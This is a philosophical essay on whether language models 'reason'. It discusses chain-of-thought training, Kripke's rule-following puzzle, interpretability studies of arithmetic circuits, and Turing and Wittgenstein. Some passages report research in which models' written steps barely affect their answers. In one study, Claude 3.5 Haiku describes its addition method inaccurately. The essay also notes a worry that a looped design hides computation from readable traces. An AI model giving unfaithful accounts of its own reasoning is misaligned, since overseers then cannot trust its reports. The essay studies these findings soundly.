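# Should we stop saying that language models reason? Eliminativism about machine thinking

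## What it would mean to drop the word "reasoning"

Eliminativism about a concept is the view that people should drop it, because it picks out nothing or picks something out too badly to be worth keeping. Philosophers have defended eliminativism about concepts such as free will, the self and belief. Eliminativism about machine thinking is the same view about words like "reasoning" and "thinking" when people apply them to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone who holds it objects to the word itself, and so claims neither that these models reason nor that they fail to.

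### One answer, four descriptions

The view has several close neighbours, and a small example keeps them apart. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, asks for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. In Raschka's illustration the model first writes down 5 and 5, works out that the product is 25, goes back, writes 3 and 7, and checks both conditions before it answers. Suppose four people read this output. They agree on every word of it, and they agree that the answer is correct. They still describe it differently:

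- "The model did not reason." This is denial.
- "There is no fact of the matter about whether it reasoned." This is a claim of indeterminacy.
- "The word 'reasoned' misleads people, so we should stop using it here." This is a practical case against the word.
- "It reasoned, but the reasoning did no work in producing the answer." This is epiphenomenalism. An epiphenomenon is something that exists and has causes, but causes nothing further in the process at issue.

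Denial, indeterminacy and epiphenomenalism are mutually exclusive. Denial implies that the model didn't reason, epiphenomenalism implies that it did, and indeterminacy implies that there is no fact either way. The practical case is advice, so anyone can combine it with any of these three positions, or with the view that the model reasoned and got to 3 and 7 that way.

The advice doesn't follow from the other claims either. "Bald" has borderline cases, and nobody wants to abolish it. So an argument from indeterminacy to elimination needs another premise, such as that the unclear cases are the ones people care about, or that the unclarity does some damage.

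Denial is the easiest of these to mistake for eliminativism, because it sounds so hostile to the word. The Substack essay *Why we should be talking about zombie reasoning* is an example. A philosopher's zombie is an imagined double of a person, with the same behaviour but no inner life, and the essay claims that AI reasoning similarly has the outputs of reasoning, and even some of the processes, without the inner life. (The essay also puts the word in inverted commas, a mild form of the practical case.) Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, take the other side. People have long understood reasoning as a path between stages of understanding, carried out in symbols, but Kempt and Lavie think current models show that many reasoning tasks don't require this. The two sides disagree about what reasoning requires, but both assume that there is a concept to disagree about,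 which an eliminativist doubts.

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the practical case. One of its examples is the paper by Wei and colleagues that popularised step-by-step output. Wei and colleagues leave open in the body of the paper whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", but their title includes "Elicits Reasoning" without scare quotes. LaCroix and colleagues coin the term "glosslighting" for this pattern, in which writers benefit from a word's everyday associations and retreat to a narrow technical definition when somebody objects. Their charge rests on foreseeable effects on readers, and they do not claim that anyone sets out to deceive. A survey of what readers take "reasoning" to imply would therefore bear on their argument, while a complete account of what goes on inside a model mostly would not.

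Epiphenomenalism, the view that a model's "reasoning" has no effect on its answers, is ambiguous because "reasoning" could mean either the written steps or the computation inside the network. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal causal impact on models' answers to mathematics questions. This finding supports epiphenomenalism about reasoning only if the written steps are the reasoning. Someone who denies that models reason could also conclude from the same figures that no reasoning took place, on the grounds that real reasoning would have affected the answers.

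### How a model comes to write out steps

A language model is an artificial neural network: many simple units in layers, with connections between them that each have a numerical weight. It operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for each token that might come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) give the example of "To be or not to", where the model might assign the highest probability to "be". The program picks a token, adds it to the sequence, and runs the longer sequence through the network again. The model produced all of its text in the number puzzle this way, including the false start.

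Developers first train the network on text and code, often trillions of words, adjusting its weights little by little so that its predictions improve. They then train it further on sample conversations and human rankings of responses, which turns a text-completer into a chatbot. The objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a model cannot reason because it only predicts tokens. That argument also ignores the later training, which has other objectives. It may still be true that language models don't reason, but showing this requires a better argument.

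A chain of thought, or trace, is the text a model writes before its final answer. The technique dates from 2022, when researchers found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt included worked examples or just asked for step-by-step thinking. Each step becomes input for the text that follows, so the trace acts as a scratch pad, and writing it also gives the model more computation before it answers. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write traces unprompted. The industry calls these "reasoning models", but the name doesn't settle whether they reason.

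The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a base model and gave it problems with checkable answers, along with a template in which an assistant "thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and puts that process between one pair of markers and the answer between another. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts. Each attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and a reward for following the format, with equal weight on the two. The researchers then scored every attempt against the rest of its group:

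Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Suppose also that all 16 follow the format, so the format reward cancels out. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

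The score applies to the whole attempt, so a trace with a blunder in the middle and the right number at the end scores as high as a flawless one. DeepSeek's researchers chose this method because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might hold the model back. With this scoring, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The traces got longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common, though the reward did not depend on it.

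The traces also came out in a mixture of English and Chinese. For the public version of the model, the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the traces more readable and performance slightly worse. So some of what makes a trace look like a person's train of thought is there because the researchers trained for readability. The steps may still help produce the answer, as they could in a mixed-language trace, but this is a reason not to judge what a trace does by how natural it sounds.

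Developers describe all this in the vocabulary under dispute. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reasoning models learn to "think before they answer", to refine their thinking process and to recognise their mistakes. It isn't always clear whether these words refer to the text a model writes or to the computation behind it. Even an ordinary model produces each token through many layers of arithmetic that never appear as text. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which runs some layers several times before any text appears. Raschka thinks the report is probably true but unconfirmed, and adds that a looped model can still write an ordinary trace, with extra computation behind each token. Kahn writes of a part of the "chain of thought" that the model does not express in natural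 language, but if a chain of thought is text, it can have no such part. The term's meaning has shifted from the text to the underlying computation, and the meaning of "reasoning" is shifting with it.

### Demons, germs and weeds

People explain one another's behaviour by beliefs, desires, thoughts and reasons, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives a typical rule: if someone wants X and believes that the best way to get X is to do Y, then, barring certain conditions, that person will tend to do Y. If a schoolchild had written out the solution to the number puzzle, we would say that the child wanted to find the two numbers, saw that 5 times 5 was too big, and therefore tried another pair. "Reasoning" is a term from folk psychology, and philosophers were arguing about whether to keep such terms long before there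 were language models.

In that older argument, "elimination" has meant two things. Sometimes a concept turns out to refer to nothing. Modern accounts of schizophrenia and Tourette's syndrome contain nothing like a malevolent spirit, so people concluded that demons had never existed. In other cases, a better vocabulary replaces a word that did refer to something real. More precise terms for infectious agents replaced talk of germs, and nobody concluded that germs had been a myth. Early eliminativists switched between the two meanings, claiming both that there are no sensations and that sensations are brain processes. William Lycan and George Pappas pointed out in 1972 that they could not consistently claim both.

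The two versions give quite different accounts of the number puzzle. If "reasoning" is like "demon", nothing that happened between "5 and 5" and "3 and 7" has the properties reasoning is supposed to have. If it is like "germ", something real happened there, and the best account of it will eventually use other terms, perhaps names for particular circuits in the network.

Plenty of real plants are weeds, but botany has no use for the category, because it depends on what people happen not to want in their gardens and cuts across the botanical kinds. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that "emotion" is a category of this sort. "Reasoning" could be another, if it lumps together the recall of a familiar solution, the use of a general procedure, and trial and error. William Ramsey objects that it is confusing to call the rejection of such categories eliminativism, since it doesn't deny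 that anything exists. *Eliminativism about consciousness* (Irvine and Sprevak, 2018) distinguishes entity eliminativism, which holds that the thing does not exist, from discourse eliminativism, which holds that serious science should stop talking about it. Both count as eliminativism on the broad definition, but the entity version needs a discovery about what exists, while the discourse version needs an argument that the talk does more harm than good.

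### Models only, or people as well

Local eliminativism would drop the word "reasoning" for language models but keep it for humans, while global eliminativism would drop it for both. The best-known argument in the area, Paul Churchland's argument against the existence of beliefs, is global.

The local view often comes with a substitute word. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Yildirim and Paul's proposal to credit models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, as distinct from people's grounded, conceptual knowledge. Goddu and colleagues replied that models don't know anything in the human sense. That reply is again a denial, and it uses the ordinary concept of knowledge.

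The demon comparison causes trouble for the local view. Demons are a candidate for elimination because none exist anywhere. If humans reason and models contain nothing of the kind, the concept of reasoning is sound, and the right conclusion is just that models do not reason. Local entity eliminativism therefore seems to be the same position as denial. To be a separate position, the local view has to claim that the word is defective when applied to models, either because it has no clear application there or because it misleads.

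Global eliminativism avoids this problem but is much harder to accept. One argument for it came from neural networks. In 1990 Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon considered networks that spread each piece of stored information across many connections. They argued that no separate part of such a network both represents a particular proposition and has its own causal effects, so nothing in it is a good candidate for a belief. If human memory works the same way, then people have no beliefs either, at least as folk psychology conceives of them.

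Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel replied that careful enough analysis can identify causally relevant pieces of stored information even in a distributed network. Daniel Dennett and John Heil replied that folk psychology never required such distinct pieces. Research on language models has strengthened the first reply. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which researchers erase information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, and the model then gets worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. This result counts against the idea that we can't identify where a distributed network carries a particular piece of information that affects what it does, though it falls far short of finding a belief.

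### Unclear states and an unclear word

"There is no fact of the matter" can mean that nothing fixes which rule the model follows or what its internal states represent (indeterminacy of states). It can also mean that nothing in the meaning of "reasoning" settles whether the word applies to a system like this (indeterminacy of the word).

The standard example of an unclear state comes from frogs. Some state of a frog's nervous system occurs when a fly goes past, and occasionally when a bee does, so it could represent a fly or a fly-or-bee. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents a fly-or-bee, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. Most naturalistic theories reply that a state represents what it has the function of detecting, and that it gets this function from a history of selection. Millière and Buckner think that training could play the role of that history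 for a language model. Someone who finds this unconvincing will say that several interpretations fit the state that precedes "3 and 7", as they do the frog's, and that nothing makes one of them correct.

The unclear meaning of "reasoning" is a separate problem from the one about states, and could outlast it. Even if researchers had a full map of the network and everyone accepted what each state represents, people could still disagree about whether to call the process reasoning, because philosophical accounts of reasoning range from very demanding ones (the reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion) to ones that some animals without language can satisfy. More facts about the network would not settle this disagreement, so they would have to look at how people use the word or agree on a use for it.

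LaCroix and colleagues read Wei and colleagues as using "reasoning" to mean the production of intermediate text before a solution. On that definition, the word is clear, and the model in the number puzzle certainly reasoned, because anyone can read the intermediate text it produced. But the definition doesn't settle whether any state inside the network was about the number 7.

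## Does a model that adds follow a definite rule?

Addition is a good test case for the indeterminacy of states because nobody disputes the right answers, so any uncertainty about which rule an adding system follows can't come from arithmetic. The classic argument that it is always unclear which rule is being followed comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke was writing about people, which matters a good deal when the argument is applied to machines.

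### 125 or 5

Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. (Everybody's experience of addition stops somewhere, and a low number keeps the example simple.) This person now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" the person has always meant a different function, which Kripke names quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

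If the person meant addition, the answer that fits their past use of the word is 125. If they meant quus, it is 5, because neither 68 nor 57 is less than 57. Both rules give the same answer for every sum they have done so far.

The sceptic agrees that adding 68 and 57 gives 125, but asks which fact about the person made the word "plus" stand for addition. Barman, Naim and Asher note in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) that this differs from the usual worry about induction. That worry is about whether the future will resemble the past. Kripke's sceptic lets us know everything about the person's past and still asks what in it settles the meaning of "plus".

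A person's past sums don't settle which function they meant by "plus", since a finite list of sums fits infinitely many functions. Learning a method that covers new numbers, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result, doesn't settle it either. By "count" the person may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that it gives 5 if one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles. Any instruction for interpreting "plus" consists of words or symbols, and the sceptic can reinterpret those too.

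Kripke argues that a person's dispositions don't settle which function they mean either. Someone asked for 68 + 57 yesterday would have said 125, and they had that disposition even though nobody asked. But dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are so long that a person would die before finishing reading them. People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. If their dispositions determined which function they mean, those mistakes would be correct answers to a slightly different function. More generally, meaning addition is supposed to settle what someone *should* say, while a disposition concerns what they *will* say.

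Kripke argues that simplicity can't settle whether a person meant addition or quus, even though quus looks absurdly contrived. Simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about some fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact about what the person meant. Preferring the simpler description doesn't explain what it is for the person to have meant addition.

Kripke argued that inspecting a machine doesn't settle which rule it follows. A real calculator handles a limited number of digits, and its parts wear out. If it displays 5 for 68 + 57, that could be a fault, or it could be the correct output of a quus machine. For Kripke, the answer depends on what the designer intended. (The philosopher James Ross accepted that machines are indefinite in this way but held that human thought is not, and so is not physical.) The question is harder to settle for a language model, because no designer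 wrote its method of adding. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) likewise observe that engineers design a chatbot but not the form and content of each thing it outputs.

When Barman and colleagues apply the argument to language models, the training text takes the place of the person's past sums. A trained network has something like dispositions, since it assigns probabilities to answers even for sums nobody has typed in. The sceptic then asks why we should assume the new sums follow the same pattern as the training text. Barman and colleagues accept that developers could also build in a preference for the right rule, because transformers, the type of network behind language models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure. But they reply that building in one rule doesn't show that a model can learn new rules from examples.

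They also tested models on addition. The models were almost perfect on numbers no longer than those in their training, but accuracy collapsed on longer ones. They tried six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but none stopped accuracy from collapsing beyond it.

This collapse resembles quus, with the training length in place of 57, but Kripke's sceptical problem would arise just the same for a model that never collapsed, since there would always be longer numbers that nobody had tried. People also fail at long sums in their heads, and we usually blame their memory rather than conclude that they meant something else by "plus". Barman and colleagues anticipate this comparison and reply that a system that had learned the rule should get worse gradually. That seems reasonable, and the sudden collapse is decent evidence that these models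 learned a method tied to particular lengths. But that is a definite claim about what the models do, which puts it closer to denial than to indeterminacy.

### Two routes to 95

Researchers can trace a language model's computation and change parts of it, which Kripke's sceptic never had to consider in detail. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, as it computed 36 + 59. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that they could label by checking which inputs activated them.

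They found two pathways running in parallel. One approximates the sum, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" feeding into a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other finds only the last digit, but finds it exactly. In that pathway, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" feeds into one for "the sum ends in 5", which works like looking up an entry in a memorised table. Together the two pathways give 95.

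The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but when the researchers traced the answer again, they found the same two pathways. They suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add by a separate process, so there is no reason to expect its explanation to match its method.

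Carrying and the two-pathway method give the same answers when both work, so "which rule does it follow?" could mean which function the model computes (addition or quus) or which procedure it uses to compute it. The tracing is good evidence about the procedure, but the model's own account of it was wrong.

The last-digit feature also turned up in places that don't look like sums. In an academic citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering starts from 1959. The feature for 6 and 9 was active, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So the feature does the same job in quite different contexts, which makes it less plausible that the model follows a rule with arbitrary exceptions for particular contexts. Interventions like this one matter because the diagrams are indirect. As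 *Circuit Tracing* explains, the researchers trace steps through a "replacement model", in which more interpretable components approximate parts of the original network.

A later study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), measures how much of the adding a small circuit does in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February, rather than moving around an internal circle of twelve months as the researchers had expected. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

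The model represents each number by its position on several circles, and each circle gives the remainder after division by a different number. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same research, works through 6 + 8. The sum has a remainder of 0 on the circle for 2, 4 on the circle for 5, and 4 on the circle for 10. Together with the positions on the larger circles, these remainders identify the answer as 14.

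Most of this happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead switched off all the other neurons of that kind in the layer, accuracy fell only to 86%. They also copied activity from one question into another. Activity from "six months after August" made the model output 14 when they inserted it into an ordinary sum, and activity from 6 + 8 made it output February when they inserted it into a question about months.

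The transplants also helped locate mistakes. Llama gets some of the longer month questions wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October. In 63% of the transplants from questions it got wrong, the inserted activity still produced the correct sum, which is 30 for the October question. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month.

### What the circuit leaves open

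Some people think that finding a model's mechanism amounts to finding the rule it follows. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after a fixed total. The network adds by rotating points on circles, and the paper treats this as the principle it learned. One could say the same of Llama. The 28 neurons respond in regular, repeating patterns as the sum increases, and Feucht and colleagues describe nothing that would change the procedure once a number gets too big.

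But one of their results is surprisingly close to Kripke's example. When they transplanted activity from a month question into a sum, the model's probability for 114 went up as well as its probability for 14, and sometimes 114 came out ahead. The circles they found correspond to division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and 14 and 114 leave the same remainder in every case. So the two numbers have the same position on every circle. In the study's month questions the total is never more than 36. Suppose, then, that there are two candidate rules:

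- add the numbers;
- add the numbers and keep only the last two digits.

The two rules give the same answer to all of those questions. Does the state that leads to "February" represent 14 or "some number ending in 14"?

General criteria for representation don't decide this. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that a system represents a feature if some internal state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. In the month questions, a state that carries information about the total carries exactly as much about its last two digits. Yetman's criteria are meant to show *that* language models have representations, and he deliberately leaves open *what* the models represent.

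More detail about the mechanism would help, though. On ordinary sums up to 100 + 100 the model is usually right, so something in it must distinguish 14 from 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may simply never need the hundreds place when it works with months. If researchers confirmed this, they would have good grounds to say that the month circuit tracks the last two digits and that ordinary addition involves something more. So it isn't true that the mechanism only adds more facts to interpret. It rules out candidates that behaviour alone leaves open. (There are gaps in what researchers know about this mechanism. To steer the model's answers by moving positions on the circles, they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, and Goodfire calls the story compelling but incomplete.)

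Knowing the mechanism doesn't settle which of the model's answers are mistakes. The intact model gets about 5% of its sums wrong. But if its rule is whatever the circuit computes, it made no errors and was following an odd rule that agrees with addition about 95% of the time. To count those answers as errors, we need a standard from outside the circuit. This is Kripke's objection to dispositions again, and a complete wiring diagram wouldn't answer it, because the diagram also describes what the system will do, not what it should do.

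### Training as the source of the standard

Theories that base content on function, and so allow a frog to be wrong about a bee, could also supply the missing standard for Llama. Training adjusted the network towards right answers, and the adding circuit is there because it helped to produce them. So the circuit's function is to add, and the 5% it gets wrong are malfunctions, just as a skipped beat is a malfunction in a heart, whose function is to pump blood.

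Training a model to predict the next token seems to reward it only for getting the text right, which would give its internal states functions that concern text, not the world. Millière and Buckner report Mollo and Millière's answer, that later training changes this. When developers train a model on human preferences, they favour internal states that contribute to factually accurate answers, and those states can thereby acquire the function of keeping track of the facts. If this is right, a model needs the right training history to represent things outside language, and having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient.

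This approach also makes some claims about error testable. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Millière and Buckner propose checking whether the internal state that normally tracks grammatical number is plural, and then shifting it to singular. If the verb then comes out right, that is evidence that the state misrepresented the subject and caused the mistake. In the October example, by contrast, the state was correct and a later step went wrong. This distinction is useful to anyone trying to fix the model, and it's hard to see how to draw it without assuming that the state is supposed to stand for 30.

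Kripke's sceptic can reply that training is finite too. A circuit that helped with every sum in training did so by adding, but it equally did so by computing a version of quus whose threshold is above the largest number in the training text. The function theorist can say that the threshold had no effect on training, so it can't help explain why the circuit is there. But the correct sums of numbers above the threshold had no effect on training either.

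So the theory seems to give a partial answer. Within the range that training covered, all the rival rules agree, so an answer that departs from them is an error whichever rule the model follows. That includes most of the mistakes people care about in practice. Far outside that range, the history of training doesn't obviously favour addition over its rivals, and we would probably call a wrong answer an error only because *we* are using the model to add.

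### Can words have a meaning that nobody intended?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a similar argument about the words a model outputs. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has the right sort of intentions, and that language models lack such intentions. If they are right, the "95" a model outputs isn't about a number, however the circuit works.

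In one example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" after mistaking something there for the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and so takes Sita to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false, because Sita meant the animal. They extend the point from ambiguous words to all words, because the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and the speaker's intentions are needed to connect them with the conventions of one. These intentions can be implicit. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal led to the word "bat".

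According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, models don't have even implicit intentions of this kind. A network of the same design can process text, proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it marks the data as language. They compare the word "and" with a logic gate that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. The inputs could represent the truth of two statements or the states of two switches in an electrical panel, and nothing in the gate's structure determines which. They also imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If texts in the two languages had the same statistics, training would produce the same model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that people find the output meaningful because they pretend that a competent speaker produced it, and so give it an "ersatz meaning".

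One of their supporting claims, that a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever thing the word refers to, looks weak. This is true of the first step, but later layers adjust each word's representation to its context, and Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models distinguish senses of a word in this way. The English* argument doesn't depend on that claim. But the argument won't persuade people who think that meaning depends partly on a speaker's community, since they already accept that identical models in different communities could output words with different meanings.

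Stone and Stojnić reject the premise that meaning needs intentions, using examples from human speech. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but a slip of the tongue turns "cats" into "rats". The contestant didn't intend to say "rats", yet the sentence is false rather than meaningless, and the contestant loses the point. Or suppose a doctor texts "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse by mistake, meaning to send it to the doctor's child. A nurse who carries out a test at 4pm can fairly claim to have followed instructions. If words had meaning only when the right intention lay behind them, a lot of ordinary human talk would only seem meaningful.

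Stone and Stojnić themselves appeal to which word the speaker's language system selected and to the history connecting it with earlier uses of that word. Their account leads to the same conclusion about Sita, because Sita's mind selected the word for the animal. It also applies to chatbots, which pick up words with such histories from their training text. Stone and Stojnić compare chatbots to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves even though the program doesn't intentionally follow the rules.

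I find the slips of the tongue hard to explain away, and they make a strong case that the "95" on the screen means ninety-five. But Stone and Stojnić set aside whether a chatbot itself means anything by its words, and their argument doesn't address what the 28 neurons in Llama represent. A model's output could have determinate content even if its internal states did not.

### Does the argument apply to people too?

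Arguments of this kind seem to apply to people as well, and the trouble with the slips of the tongue is part of that wider problem. Sita's concept of a bat is presumably some pattern of neural activity, and we can ask what makes that pattern stand for one thing and not another, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask about the logic gate. They describe implicit beliefs as internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with them. But the logic gate was meant to show that a matching structure leaves the interpretation open. If correspondence and a role in behaviour are enough, then Llama's positions on circles are at least candidates for representing numbers. Otherwise, Sita's neural pattern also needs something more to stand for bats.

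Kripke's argument also applies to people, and more obviously, since they were its original target. A brain has a finite past, finite dispositions and parts that fail. So anyone who concludes that people follow a definite rule but models don't has to find a relevant difference between them.

Other people are the most promising candidate for what makes an answer correct. Kripke accepted that no inner fact makes 125 the right answer. In his solution, a community corrects its members, and someone counts as meaning addition if their answers agree with everyone else's often enough. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) similarly traces the norms of language to its social function. Barman and colleagues think this separates people from models, because speakers keep correcting one another, while a benchmark only compares a model's answers with a fixed record of past judgments.

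This difference is real, but it probably isn't enough to support the conclusion. Models receive an enormous amount of correction during training. Their weights usually stay fixed afterward, but a person who stopped learning arithmetic at twelve still means addition by "plus". And if the community's practice determines whether an answer is correct, it can do so for a model's answer too, just as the rules of chess apply to a program's moves.

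So the parity objection looks sound against the local view. Kripke's argument gives no reason to say that rule-following is indefinite in language models in particular. Some smaller indeterminacies remain, such as the one between 14 and "a number ending in 14". Researchers can find these one by one and sometimes resolve them, and there is no reason to think that brains are free of them.

Kripke's solution also doesn't support the conclusion a global eliminativist could draw from all this, that nobody, human or machine, follows definite rules. Kripke gave up the idea that an inner fact underlies "she means addition by 'plus'", but kept the sentence because people need it to decide whose sums to trust. By that standard, we can say that Llama adds when it works out 6 + 8, and can refuse to say so about a model whose answers become unreliable when the numbers get longer.

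## Is "Can machines think?" a question with an answer?

People agree on what addition is, so they can tell whether a model adds, but they have no comparable agreement about thinking. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing asked "Can machines think?" but declined to define "machine" or "think". He argued that if ordinary use fixed the meanings of these words, a Gallup poll would settle the question, which he thought absurd. So he replaced the question with one about a game.

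### Turing's game

In Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator's questions. The interrogator tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, missing the correct sum of 105721 by 100, as a person might.

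Turing didn't offer the game as a definition of thinking. He considered the objection that a machine might lose the game because what it does, though it "ought to be described as thinking", is so unlike human thought. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that we needn't worry about it if a machine can play the game well. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* likewise finds no basis in the 1950 paper for a behaviourist reading, on which thinking is just behaving in a certain way.

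That objection makes sense only if "thinking" means something apart from the game. Yet Turing later called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In the next sentence he predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The two remarks are consistent if he believed that the word had no settled application to machines in 1950 and that speakers would eventually give it one. On this reading he was at most partly an eliminativist, since he dropped the question but expected people to keep using the word.

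Millière and Buckner report that language models reliably pass short, controlled versions of the game. So the replacement question has an answer, at least in its five-minute form, but people still argue about whether the models think. Turing half expected this, and admitted that he could not altogether abandon the original question because opinions would differ about whether his substitute was appropriate.

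Turing's prediction about language has come partly true. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, separates two things that Turing combined, the use of words and educated opinion. Ordinary people now talk to chatbots every day and treat the replies much as they would treat a knowledgeable person's, so in Rapaport's view the use of words has changed. Expert opinion has not settled in the same way, and anyone who says that a chatbot thinks can still expect to be contradicted. Rapaport uses the word "computer", which once meant a person who calculates, to show how such a change can happen. By 1950 Turing was writing about "human computers" and "digital computers", so the word had come to cover both kinds. The meaning of "think" could widen in the same way.

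### Liquefying a gas and the colour of 3

*Empirical Investigations* reports a small version of the poll that Turing thought absurd, which Livengood and Sytsma ran before ChatGPT existed. They asked separate groups whether a machine, a computer or a robot could think. About 26% said yes for a machine, 36% for a computer and 48% for a robot. But everyone in the robot group agreed that robots are machines, so if a robot could think, a machine could. The groups were small (between 56 and 75 people), and only the gap between "machine" and "robot" was statistically significant. Still, the gap suggests that some answers depended on a word's associations rather than on a settled view about thinking.

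Livengood and Sytsma argue that careful research into how people use the words "machine" and "think" could show what sort of question this is, though they don't want to decide the answer by vote. If people take thinking to require a soul and take machines to have none, the answer is no by definition. If they take thinking to be calculating, and call anything that calculates a machine, the answer is yes by definition, provided that anything thinks at all. If the meanings of the words don't settle the answer, somebody has to build a machine and see whether it thinks. Their respondents' explanations included versions of all three views. Religious respondents were also much less likely than the others to say that a machine could think (7% against 42%).

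The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose lectures Turing attended in 1939, had a different reason for finding the question strange. In the *Blue Book*, dictated in the 1930s, he contrasted it with "Can a machine liquefy a gas?", a question that people a century earlier might not have been able to answer but an engineer could have settled. "A machine thinks" seemed to him more like "The number 3 has a colour". He also compared it with the claim that a machine can't have toothache, which people don't make because they have examined many machines and found none in pain.

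According to Livengood and Sytsma, Turing thought the question could be replaced with a clearer, closely related one, but Wittgenstein thought that replacing a puzzling question doesn't resolve the puzzle. No clearer question could replace "What colour is 3?", for example. Livengood and Sytsma infer that if a machine wins Turing's game, someone who finds the idea of a thinking machine nonsensical will conclude that the game doesn't test for thinking, rather than change their mind. Many people have responded to language models this way.

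Wittgenstein would not necessarily have ruled out thinking machines. Nyiri, in *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness*, quotes a 1930 notebook entry: "Thinking is the use of symbols". A language model processes almost nothing but symbols, but it is about as hard to say whether it *uses* them in Wittgenstein's sense as it is to say whether it thinks.

### A decision mistaken for a discovery

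Tiuninas (2025), in *The Hard Problems of AI*, develops Wittgenstein's ideas into a general argument against debates over whether AI is conscious, intelligent or creative. Participants usually list criteria for one of these properties and then check whether an AI system meets them. Tiuninas thinks this procedure mistakenly assumes that there is a hidden extra fact behind the observable signs and that the word for the property has a definite boundary.

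The argument about hidden facts uses another of Wittgenstein's examples, in which everyone has a box that only they can look into and calls what is inside it a "beetle". People could use the word successfully even if some of the boxes were empty. Tiuninas concludes that when we call other people conscious, we are using a model that helps us explain and predict what they do, rather than reporting something we have found inside them.

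Tiuninas focuses mainly on "conscious" but holds that the same objections apply to the other words. The comparison with the beetle is weak for "reasoning", however, because researchers can look inside a model, as they did when they traced how one added 36 and 59. If reasoning is a particular kind of process, such findings can bear on whether what a model does counts as reasoning.

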